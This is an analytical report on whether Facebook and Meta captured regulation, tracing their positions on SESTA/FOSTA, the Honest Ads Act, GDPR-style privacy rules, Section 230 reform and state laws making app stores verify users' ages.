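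The Internet Association got part of what it had asked for. The amendment added "knowingly" to the definition but did not add a separate requirement of intent. Others had also asked for changes. In September, the law professor Eric Goldman (2017) pointed out in *Written Remarks of Professor Eric Goldman* that the original bill would remove the protection for taking down offensive material, although Portman said it wouldn't. Goldman proposed a simple redraft to preserve that protection, and the November text largely preserved it in a different way. The American Civil Liberties Union also recognised "meaningful improvements" in the amendment, in a letter restating its opposition to the bill (ACLU, 2017).

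### Why small companies objected

The opponents' main economic argument concerned the cost of being sued. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2017), the start-up advocacy group Engine, R Street, Goldman and others warned that legal bills could close a small platform even if it won. Established platforms might accept the same risk as a cost of doing business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote that Amazon and eBay could probably afford the lawyers to survive a wave of lawsuits, but that small start-ups, including their would-be competitors, could not.

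Goldman explained that Section 230 had let new sites challenge the market leader without matching its spending on editors and moderators, because a missed post would not bankrupt them. Before 1996, he recalled, lawyers told online services either to screen everything and accept liability for whatever they missed, or to look at as little as possible so that nobody could accuse them of knowing what was there. He expected SESTA to bring this choice back and lead some services to stop looking for trafficking at all.

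This entry-barrier argument is plausible for legal fees, but the cost of liability for users' posts also grows with a site's size. A site with two billion users gives traffickers more opportunities than one with two thousand, and it is a richer defendant for victims' lawyers to sue. In Techdirt's *How The Internet Association's Support For SESTA Just Hurt Facebook*, Cathy Gellis argued that the bill would hit Facebook especially hard. Every Facebook user who allows comments on a post also hosts other people's speech, so the bill put the company's users at risk as well as the company.

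Oracle, IBM and Disney all backed the bill, which placed almost no burden on them. Insurance Journal notes that they hosted little public content from users and were often at odds with the big platforms. The theory of raising rivals' costs fits them better than it fits Facebook, which was accepting a burden on its own main product.

### The case for the law

The bill's supporters believed the existing law left victims without a remedy. Federal prosecutors could charge Backpage but might not, and victims seeking damages had to get past Section 230. Wagner said the aim was to "give victims a pathway to justice". In a Senate speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act*, a supporter argued that Congress had never meant to protect sites that deliberately facilitated trafficking, and that courts had made clear they needed Congress to change the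 wording.

Local prosecutors had a similar complaint. The New Republic quotes Cy Vance, then Manhattan's district attorney, as saying that his office convicted traffickers "in case after case" but could not pursue the websites that had profited from their advertisements. After the committee vote, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Senate Committee Unanimously Passes Bill to Stop Online Sex Trafficking* called the bill the most important anti-trafficking legislation in nearly twenty years. Portman thought the danger to other sites was small and described the change to Section 230 as "a very narrow carve-out".

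The opponents never had a good answer on civil suits. Waiting for the grand jury, as Goldman advised, might have led to the conviction of Backpage's owners, but it would not have given victims a right to sue the next such site. The supporters' claim that the law was needed to shut Backpage down was weaker, because federal authorities seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed the bill, and charged its executives under older laws.

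### A narrower alternative fails

In December 2017 Bob Goodlatte, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, offered a rewritten version of FOSTA that relied on a new federal crime aimed at people who ran prostitution sites. The i2Coalition (2017), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, supported this "targeted method". The large platforms also supported it, in the Internet Association's *Statement In Support* (2017).

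The House then added SESTA's main provisions to Goodlatte's bill and passed the combined bill on 27 February 2018. The infrastructure companies withdrew their support. In its *Statement On Passage*, the i2Coalition said the addition had blurred a narrowly drafted bill, and expressed deep concern for small and medium-sized businesses. Politico reported in *Senate Passes Sex Trafficking Bill in Defeat for Weakened Tech Industry* that Engine and NetChoice, another trade association, were still trying to stop or weaken the legislation. Facebook and the Internet Association still supported the bill. The Senate passed it by 97 to 2 on 21 March, and President Trump signed it on 11 April.

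The final text, U.S. Congress' *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), keeps the November definition word for word. It also creates a crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that their conduct contributes to sex trafficking.

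### What the law did

Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not take the legal risk without endangering its other services. Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, dropped Switter, a social network for sex workers. Its general counsel said the decision was related to the company's attempts to understand "a very bad law". *FOSTA in a Legal Context*, a legal analysis published by the sex workers' advocacy group Hacking//Hustling, says companies appear to have reacted as though the law created broad new liability, before any court had interpreted its changes to Section 230. Goldman's prediction that sites would stop moderating came true for a few Backpage replacements hosted in Poland, which announced that nobody reviewed their content, but mainstream American companies mostly removed more content.

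On 1 May 2018, twenty days after the law was signed and less than six weeks after Craigslist closed its personals, Facebook announced a dating service. The timing made people suspicious, but it can't show by itself that Facebook had the service in mind when it endorsed SESTA in November 2017. Tinder and the other large dating apps stayed in business, and a dating service exposed Facebook to more liability under the new law.

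Federal prosecutors rarely charged the new crime that FOSTA created. GAO found that by March 2021 they had brought one aggravated case, against the owner of cityxguide.com, who later pleaded guilty. A judge had acquitted the defendant on an earlier charge without the aggravating elements. From 2014 to 2020 the Department of Justice brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled sites in the online sex market, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering laws. Officials told GAO that those laws had worked well and that FOSTA was still new. One person had sought damages for a violation of the new criminal provision, and a court had dismissed the case.

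Congress had asked GAO to study only the new crime, so GAO's report doesn't measure how often victims or state prosecutors used the exceptions to Section 230, which were the main purpose of SESTA.

Courts later read the law more narrowly than its opponents had feared. In 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington allowed a free-speech challenge to proceed and suggested that the law might reach a forum where sex workers discussed payment services. In 2023 it rejected the challenge, interpreting the new crime to cover aiding and abetting prostitution rather than speech about it. In a 2022 case against Reddit, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that victims could use the exception only if the website's own conduct had violated the criminal trafficking law. The court based that decision on the clause about underlying conduct that the November deal had introduced.

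Facebook still faced lawsuits. When the bill passed, Annie McAdams, a lawyer who had sued Backpage, told reporters that traffickers had often first contacted her clients through Facebook or Instagram. She added, "We're just getting started." In 2021 the Supreme Court of Texas let trafficking victims sue Facebook under a state trafficking statute but dismissed their negligence claims.

There is worrying evidence of harm to sex workers, but the harm is hard to attribute to the law. In a 2018 survey of sex workers by COYOTE-RI, an advocacy group, 60% of respondents said that FOSTA had led them to take less safe clients. The share who screened clients fell from 92% to 63%. In a later survey by Hacking//Hustling, a third of respondents reported more violence. Both groups opposed the law and surveyed people online, so the respondents may not be typical. Police in San Antonio made 58% more prostitution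 arrests from March to August 2018 than in the same months of 2017, which is consistent with sex workers moving from websites to the street.

Brookings also cites a 2019 study by the economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp, who examined the earlier spread of Craigslist's erotic services section from city to city. The section's arrival coincided with a 10% to 17% fall in the murder rate for women, with no similar fall for men. This is better evidence that such sites protect people, but it concerns one site years before FOSTA. And GAO concluded that nobody can separate the law's effects on the online sex market from those of Backpage's seizure, because the two came five days apart.

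GAO found that the market fragmented, many sites moved overseas, and investigators had more difficulty gathering evidence. Backpage had generally answered their legal requests. None of these studies measured what the law cost small social networks or whether Facebook gained users from those networks.

### A plan against rivals, or a retreat?

The most direct evidence that Facebook supported the law to burden its competitors is second-hand. Techdirt's *Facebook's Policy Team Steamrolled On FOSTA By Sheryl Sandberg's Personal Priorities* (2018) reports that executives of several smaller companies, all unnamed, believed Facebook had switched sides because it could handle the liability and most of its competitors could not. The executives had reason to worry about the law, but they were guessing at Facebook's motive. A year earlier, Techdirt's *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites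 Threatened By SESTA?* had said that the bill would cement Facebook's dominance but that this was "almost certainly" not why the company supported it.

The timing fits a retreat better than an attack on smaller competitors. Congress held its first hearings with Facebook, Google and Twitter on Russian interference in the 2016 election only days before the Internet Association changed its position on SESTA. At one of them, Senator John Cornyn asked each company to keep working with Congress on the bill. Fortune (2017) also described the association's reversal as a loss for the large firms, the start of a "chipping away of Big Tech's vast power".

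According to a Bloomberg report quoted by Techdirt, Facebook's policy team argued against the bill, but Sandberg overruled the team after women in Washington lobbied her personally. Some employees wondered whether she was putting her own politics ahead of the company's interests. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Sandberg may have acted from sincere conviction, personal ambition, or both. But if Facebook had a strategy for using the law against rivals, the policy staff who opposed the bill would have been the people most likely to know about it.

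The company's conduct afterwards also looks like an effort to make peace. Emails obtained by Tech Transparency Project show that in February 2018 Facebook was arranging to film state attorneys general in a public service announcement at their conference in Washington. The bill was about to give those officials new powers to sue websites, so Facebook had reason to be on good terms with them. If the company hoped for goodwill in Congress, it got little. When Zuckerberg testified there in April about the misuse of Facebook users' data, Senator John Thune told him that FOSTA "should be a wake-up call for the tech community".

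Of the three parts of the test for capture, influence is the easiest to establish. The association said it was negotiating amendments, described one it could accept, got part of it, and endorsed the result the same day. It probably also helped the bill pass. Brookings calls the endorsement "the beginning of the end" for the opposition. Techdirt goes further, saying the bill was going nowhere until Facebook changed its mind. That is doubtful, because more than 60 senators had put their names to SESTA by January 2018, though some may have joined only after the industry gave way.

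Whether Facebook benefited is less clear. The November changes left it better off than the August bill would have, but it still had less immunity than it would have had with no law at all. It would have come out ahead only if it gained enough political credit, or its competitors were hurt enough, to make up for that loss, and nobody has shown that either happened. Its trade group's support for Goodlatte's version counts against the theory that Facebook wanted to burden its rivals, since that bill would have done much less to expose ordinary websites to lawsuits.

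Whether the industry's endorsement harmed the public depends on what Congress would have done without it. If the bill would have died, the endorsement helped cause any harm the law did to sex workers and small websites, as well as any help it gave victims. Even then, this would be an odd sort of capture, because the industry had tried to prevent the law. If Congress would have passed the August version anyway, the association's bargaining spared small websites, along with Facebook, from a broader and vaguer law.

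## Facebook's calls for new internet rules, 2018 to 2021

On 6 April 2018, five days before the trafficking bill became law, Zuckerberg endorsed another bill that would bind Facebook, on political advertising. Over the next three years he also asked for rules on harmful content, privacy and data portability, and for a change to Section 230. Congress enacted none of these measures in that period, so the evidence mostly concerns Facebook's requests and its lobbying at the time.

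### The Honest Ads Act

American broadcasters must keep public records of the political ads they sell. In October 2017, after reports that Russians had bought political ads online during the 2016 election, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain proposed extending the requirement to large websites.

The Honest Ads Act would require a platform with at least 50 million monthly visitors to keep a public file on anyone who sought to buy more than $500 of political ads in a year, according to the sponsors' summary, the U.S. Senate's *Honest Ads Act Section by Section*. The file would hold a copy of each ad, a description of the audience it targeted, the average rate charged, the candidate or issue it mentioned and the buyer's contact details. The platform would keep these records for at least four years. Ads would have to carry clear disclaimers, and platforms would have to make reasonable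 efforts to keep foreign nationals from buying them.

Facebook had helped create the gap that the bill would close. In 2011 it argued to the Federal Election Commission that its ads, like buttons and bumper stickers, were too small for a disclaimer. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's battle to kill the Honest Ads Act* reported in March 2018 that the company's lobbyists were trying to dissuade senators from advancing the bill. A congressional staffer said the lobbyists argued that a law was unnecessary because Facebook was already "voluntarily complying" with most of the bill. They also didn't want Facebook to be responsible for the public archive. The company spent nearly $3.1 million on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2017, on this bill and other issues, and hired a firm founded by Warner's former chief of staff.

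These accounts come from unnamed congressional aides and a campaign group that wanted the bill. But when Quartz asked about them, a Facebook spokesman only pointed to an earnings call on which Zuckerberg had said the company supported legislation on ad transparency. In late March Zuckerberg told Wired that most of the bill was good, that it didn't seem likely to pass, and that Facebook would do most of it anyway. He endorsed the bill on 6 April, just before he was due to testify to Congress. PBS's *Facebook 'moving ahead' with ad regulation before scheduled Congressional testimony this week* (2018) reported that he also announced identity and location checks for people running political ads. Facebook may have sincerely changed its mind that spring, but it also badly needed support in Congress.

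U.S. senators reintroduced the bill five years later. The text of the *Honest Ads Act* (2023) noted that not every platform had adopted such voluntary measures, that platforms had not enforced them reliably, and that any platform could change them at will.

The bill would have been a poor barrier to entry because the only competitors it could have burdened were other very large ones. Platforms with fewer than 50 million users would not have had to build an archive, and the 2023 version applies the same threshold to the checks on foreign buyers.

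LegiScan's *Honest Ads Act* (2017) records one hearing, in June 2018, after which the original bill died. Quartz attributed the delay partly to Facebook's lobbying. Another possible reason is that Republicans controlled the Senate, and the bill had 31 Democratic sponsors but only one Republican.

### Four requests, including a privacy law Facebook had fought

Zuckerberg's article of March 2019 asked for regulation in four areas. The only size threshold he proposed was to limit quarterly reports to major services, so the last column of this table assumes that the other rules would have applied to companies of every size.

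| Area | What the rule would have required | What Facebook already had | What a small platform would have needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Baselines for what is prohibited, systems to keep it to a minimum, quarterly reports from major services | Moderation systems and published reports | Moderation that met an outside body's standard |
| Elections | Common standards for verifying political advertisers, covering divisive issues as well as candidates | Identity checks in many countries and a searchable ad archive | Identity checks, if it sold such ads |
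| Privacy | Rights modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with sanctions | Systems built to comply in Europe | Consent procedures, ways to see and delete data, legal advice |
| Data portability | A right to move one's data to another service, and clear rules on who protects it in transit | A download tool and membership of the Data Transfer Project, an industry scheme | An export tool in a standard format |

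The praise for GDPR was the biggest surprise. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, recalled that Facebook had lobbied unsuccessfully against the law a few years earlier and had also failed to prevent German rules on hate speech.

A leaked memo describes some of Facebook's GDPR lobbying at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2013. According to Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law*, Sandberg urged Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, to be "even more active and vocal" in the debate. Ireland then held the EU's rotating presidency, and Facebook executives told its prime minister, Enda Kenny, that the draft threatened jobs and growth. A year later Sandberg warned Kenny in a letter that changes to privacy or tax law might lead Facebook to consider "different options" for investing in Europe. She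 also thanked him because his staff had "really internalised our concerns".

Osborne says he did not lobby the EU as a result of the meeting, and Facebook said the leaked documents were cherry-picked. The memo also suggests that Facebook's support for regulation may not have been a sudden change. Facebook's executives told Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge of the draft, that they supported the law, but she complained that they lobbied only on the parts they disliked.

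Facebook kept resisting the law almost until it took effect in May 2018. IAPP's *Advocates publish European Commission records of Facebook lobbying* describes documents from 2015 to early 2018 in which Facebook objected to privacy laws and to rules on illegal content. In California, the company gave $200,000 in February 2018 to a committee fighting a privacy ballot initiative. It withdrew its support in April, immediately after Zuckerberg's testimony, according to NBC News' *Zuckerberg's testimony raises new questions about Facebook's lobbying practices*.

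By March 2019 Facebook had already paid to comply with GDPR. Extending the law to the United States, as Facebook requested, would have cost it less than American companies with little European business. Daphne Keller, a platform regulation scholar at Stanford, said that many of those companies would have to invest heavily to survive an investigation by European regulators. Among Facebook's requests, this is the best example of a rule that could have raised rivals' costs. But a company that had already paid to comply and disliked conflicting rules would have made the same request even if it had no wish to harm rivals.

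The article did not mention antitrust or propose any new limit on how Facebook sells advertising. GDPR does, however, limit data collection. Brookings' *Mark Zuckerberg’s call for internet rules only goes part way* pointed out that the law requires informed consent and lets an app collect only the data it needs. Adopting GDPR in full would have constrained Facebook's business in the United States. But Facebook's later fact sheet, *The Internet Needs New Rules*, described a milder law that would recognise the value of personalised advertising and include a right to opt out of data sharing "for certain purposes".

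### What commentators made of the 2019 article

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, said the article showed Facebook giving up on self-regulation. In the group's view, Facebook wanted governments to take over decisions that angered users whichever way the company made them. The group compared this with AT&T, which embraced regulated monopoly in 1907 after independent telephone companies had wired half the country. It warned that regulation could raise costs beyond what smaller companies could afford, and that common speech standards would stop new platforms from competing by being more permissive.

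The second danger is that a standard that costs nothing to meet can still restrict competition if it prevents a newcomer from offering something different. The AT&T comparison is weaker, as the group partly acknowledged, because Facebook was more worried about its users than about ruinous competition. A reader replied beneath the post that Facebook's support for GDPR was certainly hypocritical, but that this didn't make wider adoption of GDPR's norms a bad idea.

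Brookings, which disclosed that Facebook was a donor, was much more favorable. It called the article a noteworthy act of leadership but only a partial solution, because Zuckerberg dealt with how companies collect data and ignored how they profit from it. Brookings wanted Facebook to open its data to competitors, with privacy protections.

Meyer thought Facebook mainly wanted one international standard, but doubted it could get one. For example, GDPR lets people demand the removal of some information about themselves, which would conflict with the US Constitution's protection of speech. If Facebook understood this, it was partly asking for something it knew no government could deliver.

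Of Facebook's requests, data portability sounded the most helpful to competitors. The Internet Governance Project objected that people stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and an archive of old posts does not change that. Facebook's tools let users move their photos and posts but not their friends lists, which might have helped a competitor more. The company had a reasonable privacy concern, because moving a friends list reveals information about other people. The Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony* added that Facebook owned Instagram and WhatsApp, two of the places a dissatisfied user might go.

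### The white paper and Brussels

In February 2020 Zuckerberg wrote in *Big Tech Needs More Regulation* that good regulation might hurt Facebook's business in the near term. The next day the company published a detailed paper on content, *Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020), which compared three types of regulation for countries outside the United States. Governments could require platforms to have certain systems and procedures, to meet performance targets, or to remove specific kinds of speech even where it was legal.

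Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, preferred rules that require companies to have certain systems and procedures. At a minimum, companies would publish their content standards, let people report violations, answer those reports, and notify users whose posts they removed. Governments might also require appeals, consultation and public data on enforcement. A small forum could meet most of the minimum requirements by email, though measuring how often users see prohibited posts would take more work. Bickert added that the rules should take account of a company's size so that they don't become a barrier to entry.

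The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports “Internet Regulations”?* (2021) went through the company's proposals one by one and found that Facebook already did most of what it proposed. It had adopted several of these practices after public pressure. For instance, it published its moderation standards only after someone leaked them to the Guardian.

Bickert's objections to the alternatives were stronger than this suggests. Facebook once built a tool that found terrorist propaganda that had been on the site for years. Removing this old material raised the average age of the propaganda Facebook took down, so a law that punished slow removal would have discouraged the company from building the tool. Bickert also argued that making platforms liable as publishers would force them to approve every post in advance.

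The law scholar evelyn douek called the company's concerns "real and difficult" in her review in the Berkman Klein Center's *Facebook’s White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation* (2020). Just Security's *An Ambitious Reading of Facebook's Content Regulation White Paper* went further and argued that the white paper's options could move a substantial part of Facebook's policymaking power out of the company over time.

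According to ProMarket, the regulation Facebook called for was really cooperation, in which governments would discuss the company's work at length but leave its immunity and market power alone. This criticism is correct about market power but slightly unfair about enforcement, since Bickert allowed for "regulatory consequences" if a company's procedures fell short.

EU officials made the same complaint. Zuckerberg was in Brussels the day the paper came out, while the EU was preparing laws on platform liability and on dominant "gatekeeper" platforms. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for industry, called the proposals "interesting" but "not enough: too slow, too low" on responsibilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU threatens tougher rules on hate speech after Facebook meeting* (2020). Focus Malaysia's *EU industry chief tells Facebook to adapt to EU* reports that he also criticised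 Facebook for not mentioning its market dominance. In a live debate that May, Breton told Zuckerberg to expect more regulation if Facebook did not address concerns about its business practices, according to The Star's *EU tech chief threatens Facebook's CEO with regulation* (2020).

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 required much of what Bickert had listed, including channels for reporting illegal content, explanations for removals, and appeals. It also kept the principle that a platform is not automatically liable for what its users post. Many others had also wanted the parts of Facebook's request that became law. But the act added several measures Facebook had not asked for, including risk assessments and independent audits for the largest platforms, limits on targeted advertising, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, dealt with market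 power.

### Making immunity conditional

In 2020 Zuckerberg told senators that he wanted Congress to update Section 230. In March 2021 he proposed a specific change (Zuckerberg, 2021, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*). A platform would keep its protection for certain types of unlawful content only if it could show that it had adequate systems to find and remove them. It would not be liable just because its systems missed a particular post. He said that an outside body could define "adequate" in proportion to a platform's size, but that its standard should leave out "unrelated issues like encryption".

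The proposal would have changed little for Facebook, which had automated tools to detect illegal material and over 35,000 people working on safety and security. With more than three billion users across its services, Facebook had roughly one such worker for every 86,000 users. At the same ratio, a platform with a million users would need about 12 people. A profitable company might be able to afford that, but a volunteer forum could not. Detection software would be harder to scale down because much of its development cost is fixed.

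Small platforms would also have faced a legal risk not reflected in the staffing figures. Section 230 let a website claim immunity without first proving that its moderation was good. Under Zuckerberg's proposal, a plaintiff could have argued that the site's systems were inadequate, and the site might have had to pay lawyers to defend them even if it won. Advance certification would have reduced this risk, but Zuckerberg did not say in his testimony whether the outside body would offer it.

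Facebook promised "exceptions for smaller companies" in its fact sheet, which weakens the charge that the proposal was an entry barrier. But neither document gave a threshold, so a company with 20 million users could not have known whether it would be exempt. Aaron Mackey of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had a different objection, which an exemption would not solve. If duties grow with a company's size and the standard resembles Facebook's own system, every platform has to become more like Facebook as it grows, which community-run services may not want.

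Two senators thought the proposal was self-serving, though neither offered evidence about Facebook's intentions. Ron Wyden, a Democrat who co-wrote Section 230, said Zuckerberg knew that rolling it back would "cement Facebook's position". Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, said large technology companies wanted reform only when it strengthened them "at the expense of competitors".

An attempt to steer legislation explains the proposal at least as well. A federal bill on platform accountability was already before Congress, and lawmakers in 18 states introduced bills that year to penalise platforms for removing political content. Facebook already met the condition it proposed, which made that condition far safer for it than any of these bills. But the proposal did not include a bill that lawmakers could pass instead, and Zuckerberg noted that people wanted to change Section 230 for contradictory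 reasons.

### The advertising campaign

Facebook promoted these requests with a large advertising campaign. The Markup collected the Facebook feeds of about 1,800 volunteers. Among the 1,000 ads they saw most often between November 2020 and August 2021, only one came from Facebook. In that ad, Facebook said that 25 years had passed since "comprehensive internet regulations" and that it was time for an update. Facebook aimed the ad at people interested in politics and, where The Markup could see ideological targeting, mostly at liberals. One think-tank researcher saw the message on a key-copying machine in a supermarket.

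Before Zuckerberg's March 2021 testimony, Facebook also paid for messages in Washington newsletters. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* counted 56 such sponsorships. The ads linked to a page listing what the company supported: the Honest Ads Act, the DETER Act (a similar bill against foreign election interference), privacy standards, data portability and changes to Section 230.

The campaign was wrong about the history of internet regulation. The Internet Governance Project pointed out that the 1996 law reformed telecommunications and did not comprehensively regulate the internet, and that it was false to say little had happened since. Facebook's own fact sheet lists its support for a later law, the 2018 trafficking law.

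Facebook's proposals again left out antitrust, as the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* noted, although a House subcommittee had accused the company of anticompetitive practices the year before. They also left out the ordinary, non-political advertising that earns Facebook its money. Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that assesses technology companies, thought that proposals based on existing practice could crowd out tougher ones, such as a bill then before Congress to make targeted advertising more transparent. "They're conceding on a point that they've already lost," she said of Facebook. Public interest groups had urged many of its new positions on it for a decade.

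Warner co-sponsored the Honest Ads Act, so he was well placed to judge how hard Facebook worked for the laws it publicly called for. He told The Markup that the company's "proactive engagement has been limited" and that it still sponsored groups that worked to undermine regulation. Facebook had spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020, and only five organisations spent more, so a lack of money or expertise cannot explain its limited engagement.

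### Amazon and Virginia's privacy law

In its fact sheet, Facebook cites its support for both GDPR and the privacy law Virginia passed in March 2021. Virginia's law is quite different from GDPR. It generally lets companies use a person's data for targeted advertising until that person opts out, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. It covers companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 Virginians, or 25,000 if they earn more than half their revenue from selling data, so it exempts most small firms.

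Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over four years and then drafted the bill that the legislature passed. The Markup describes a similar case in Washington state, where a legislator who worked for Microsoft sponsored a facial recognition law that passed in 2020. Corporate influence on legislation is seldom this visible. The dispute over Facebook's federal requests, for example, is about what the company hoped to achieve.

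Even so, company authorship does not prove that the public lost. Virginians had no general privacy law before, and this one gave them rights to see, correct and delete their data. They were worse off only if the legislature would otherwise have passed something stronger, or if the weak law made a stronger one less likely later. The law also exempts small firms, so it probably was not an entry barrier. If this was capture, it was weakening capture, in which a company obtains a mild law to avoid a strict one.

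### No federal law, and what that implies

None of the requests Facebook made to Congress between 2018 and 2021 had become law by the end of that period. The closest matches elsewhere were Virginia's law, whose text Amazon reportedly supplied, and Europe's, where the commissioner had publicly dismissed Facebook's version as inadequate. So the requests are poor evidence that a large company gets a rule by asking for one. Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture does not include lobbying for a rule and failing to get it.

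The record also counts against the theory that Facebook was seeking a barrier to entry. Facebook published no draft of its Section 230 proposal, and it called for lighter treatment of small platforms in both the white paper and the fact sheet. GDPR is the exception, because Facebook proposed no such relief when it asked other countries to copy that law.

But a company can also benefit when no law passes. Facebook kept its immunity and its advertising business while telling the public that it was not the obstacle to regulation. If its proposals drew attention away from stricter bills, that would be another form of weakening capture. Maréchal's argument supports this reading, but nobody has identified a stricter bill that failed because of one of Facebook's proposals, and Congress was divided enough to pass nothing even without Facebook's influence.

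The record best fits the view that Facebook called for new rules to protect its reputation. It kept its requests general and, by Warner's account, did little to get them enacted. It could also drop them when they were no longer useful. In May 2022, while Congress was considering an antitrust bill aimed at the largest platforms, Facebook spent $2.7 million on new ads. AdImpact's *Internet Regulation Campaign Spending Analysis* found that these ads promoted the company's own security and privacy practices and no longer called for regulation.

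## Meta's campaign to make app stores check ages

Meta has had more success asking legislators to make app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. It has made this request since late 2023, and four states have passed such laws. Apple and Google run the two largest app stores, so they would bear most of the work, cost and legal risk.

Meta opened the campaign with a survey it commissioned from the polling firm Morning Consult. Fortune (2023) reported that 79% of parents wanted to approve their children's downloads "in one place (such as an app store)". Apple and Google already offered parental controls over downloads, though not in the form Meta proposed.

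At the time, states were passing laws that made social media companies check ages themselves. At least 23 states considered such a law in 2024 and seven enacted one, according to LexisNexis' *New front in fight over social media age gating*. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and X, challenged these laws in court and often won. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) shows that federal judges had blocked at least parts of Utah's and Texas's social media laws before those states turned to regulating app stores in 2025. Meta's own trade group had therefore helped to block age checks by social media companies, which left room for Meta's proposal that app stores do them instead. This was probably not planned, because NetChoice also opposes age checks by app stores.

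### How the check works

Suppose a 14-year-old in Texas wants to install Instagram. The app store must verify which of four age bands the child belongs to: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. It must then get a parent's consent and send Instagram the age band and the parent's answer. Instagram doesn't receive the proof of age.

Instagram still has duties, which the law firm Wiley sets out in *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). It must build software to receive the store's signal and confirm the user's age band with it. It must also give age ratings to the app and each in-app purchase, and tell the store about significant changes so that the store can ask the parent again. Utah counts new advertisements as a significant change, but not a routine redesign. Texas makes developers delete the age data after use. Utah lets them use it only to comply with the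 law or enforce safety features, so Meta could not use it to sell advertising.

The laws require less of Instagram in how it treats the 14-year-old once it knows the child's age. JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act* notes that Texas sets no rules for default settings. Utah requires developers to apply whatever age-related safety settings they have created, so a developer that has created none has nothing to apply. Louisiana also requires developers to consider age data they have collected themselves.

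The signal could also create a legal problem for Meta. Federal privacy law requires a parent's consent before a company knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. If an app store sends Instagram a signal that a user is 11, Meta can no longer claim it didn't know the user was under 13.

The laws apply to nearly every publicly available app. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) describes only narrow exceptions, such as settings apps and device drivers. A one-person company that sells a calculator app therefore has to handle age signals, which adds a fixed compliance cost. But Meta has little to gain from hurting a calculator company, so this burden is more likely a side effect than the purpose.

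### Where the laws stand

| State | Passed | Status | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | March 2025 | Main duties start on 6 May 2027 | Private lawsuits only |
| Texas | May 2025 | In force since 28 May 2026, while an appeal continues | State attorney general, and some consumer lawsuits |
| Louisiana | June 2025 | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | State attorney general only |
| Alabama | February 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general may set rules on how stores verify ages |

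In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the Texas law days before it was due to take effect. The judge found that the law probably violated the constitutional protection of speech because it regulated apps according to their content. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended that order on 28 May 2026. Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal* reports that the appeals judges expected Texas to show that the lower court was wrong.

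The law's opponents then asked the Supreme Court to block it. Justice Samuel Alito refused on 6 July in two one-sentence orders, according to ABC13 Houston's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026). Orders that short are poor evidence of whether the full court would uphold the law.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group to which Meta belongs, asked a court to block Utah's law. The legislature then removed the state's power to enforce the law, which left no state enforcer to sue, and the two sides agreed to end the case without a ruling on the law.

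Louisiana's legislators have changed their minds about how much to require of app developers. When the bill was in committee in May 2025, Senator John Morris amended it to divide the duties more evenly between stores and developers. Its sponsor, Representative Kim Carver, said he did not want to "absolve" Meta or any other developer, as Privacy Daily's *Tech Industry Divided Over Advancing Louisiana App Store Bill* (2025) reported. But a 2026 amendment lets developers generally rely on the store's information about a user's age and the parent's consent. This benefits Meta, as well as small developers that would have struggled to do the checks themselves.

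In Congress, Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James have sponsored versions of a federal App Store Accountability Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the House version by 26 votes to 23 in March 2026, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. The bill has not become law.

Bills that put duties on the platforms themselves have drawn much broader support. The House passed one, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A Senate committee unanimously approved another in August (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The Senate bill would give social media companies a legal duty to prevent certain harms to children, such as eating disorders and depression. If Meta hoped app-store checks would displace stricter federal bills, that has not happened yet.

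### Meta's lobbying and the Digital Childhood Alliance

There is good evidence that Meta pushed for these laws. *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), a Bloomberg story republished by Insurance Journal, said that the company had lobbied for the Utah and Louisiana laws and backed similar proposals in 20 states. LexisNexis reports that Meta persuaded Carver to support the idea in Louisiana.

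Kiowa County Press' *Big tech giants battle over competing age verification bills* counted 12 Meta lobbyists in Louisiana, 13 in Texas, 14 in Ohio and four in Alabama, based on state ethics filings. Meta had paid the Louisiana lobbyists at least $324,992 in total. These figures leave out Meta's election spending. They also don't show how much of the lobbyists' time went to age checks, since Meta has other business in those states.

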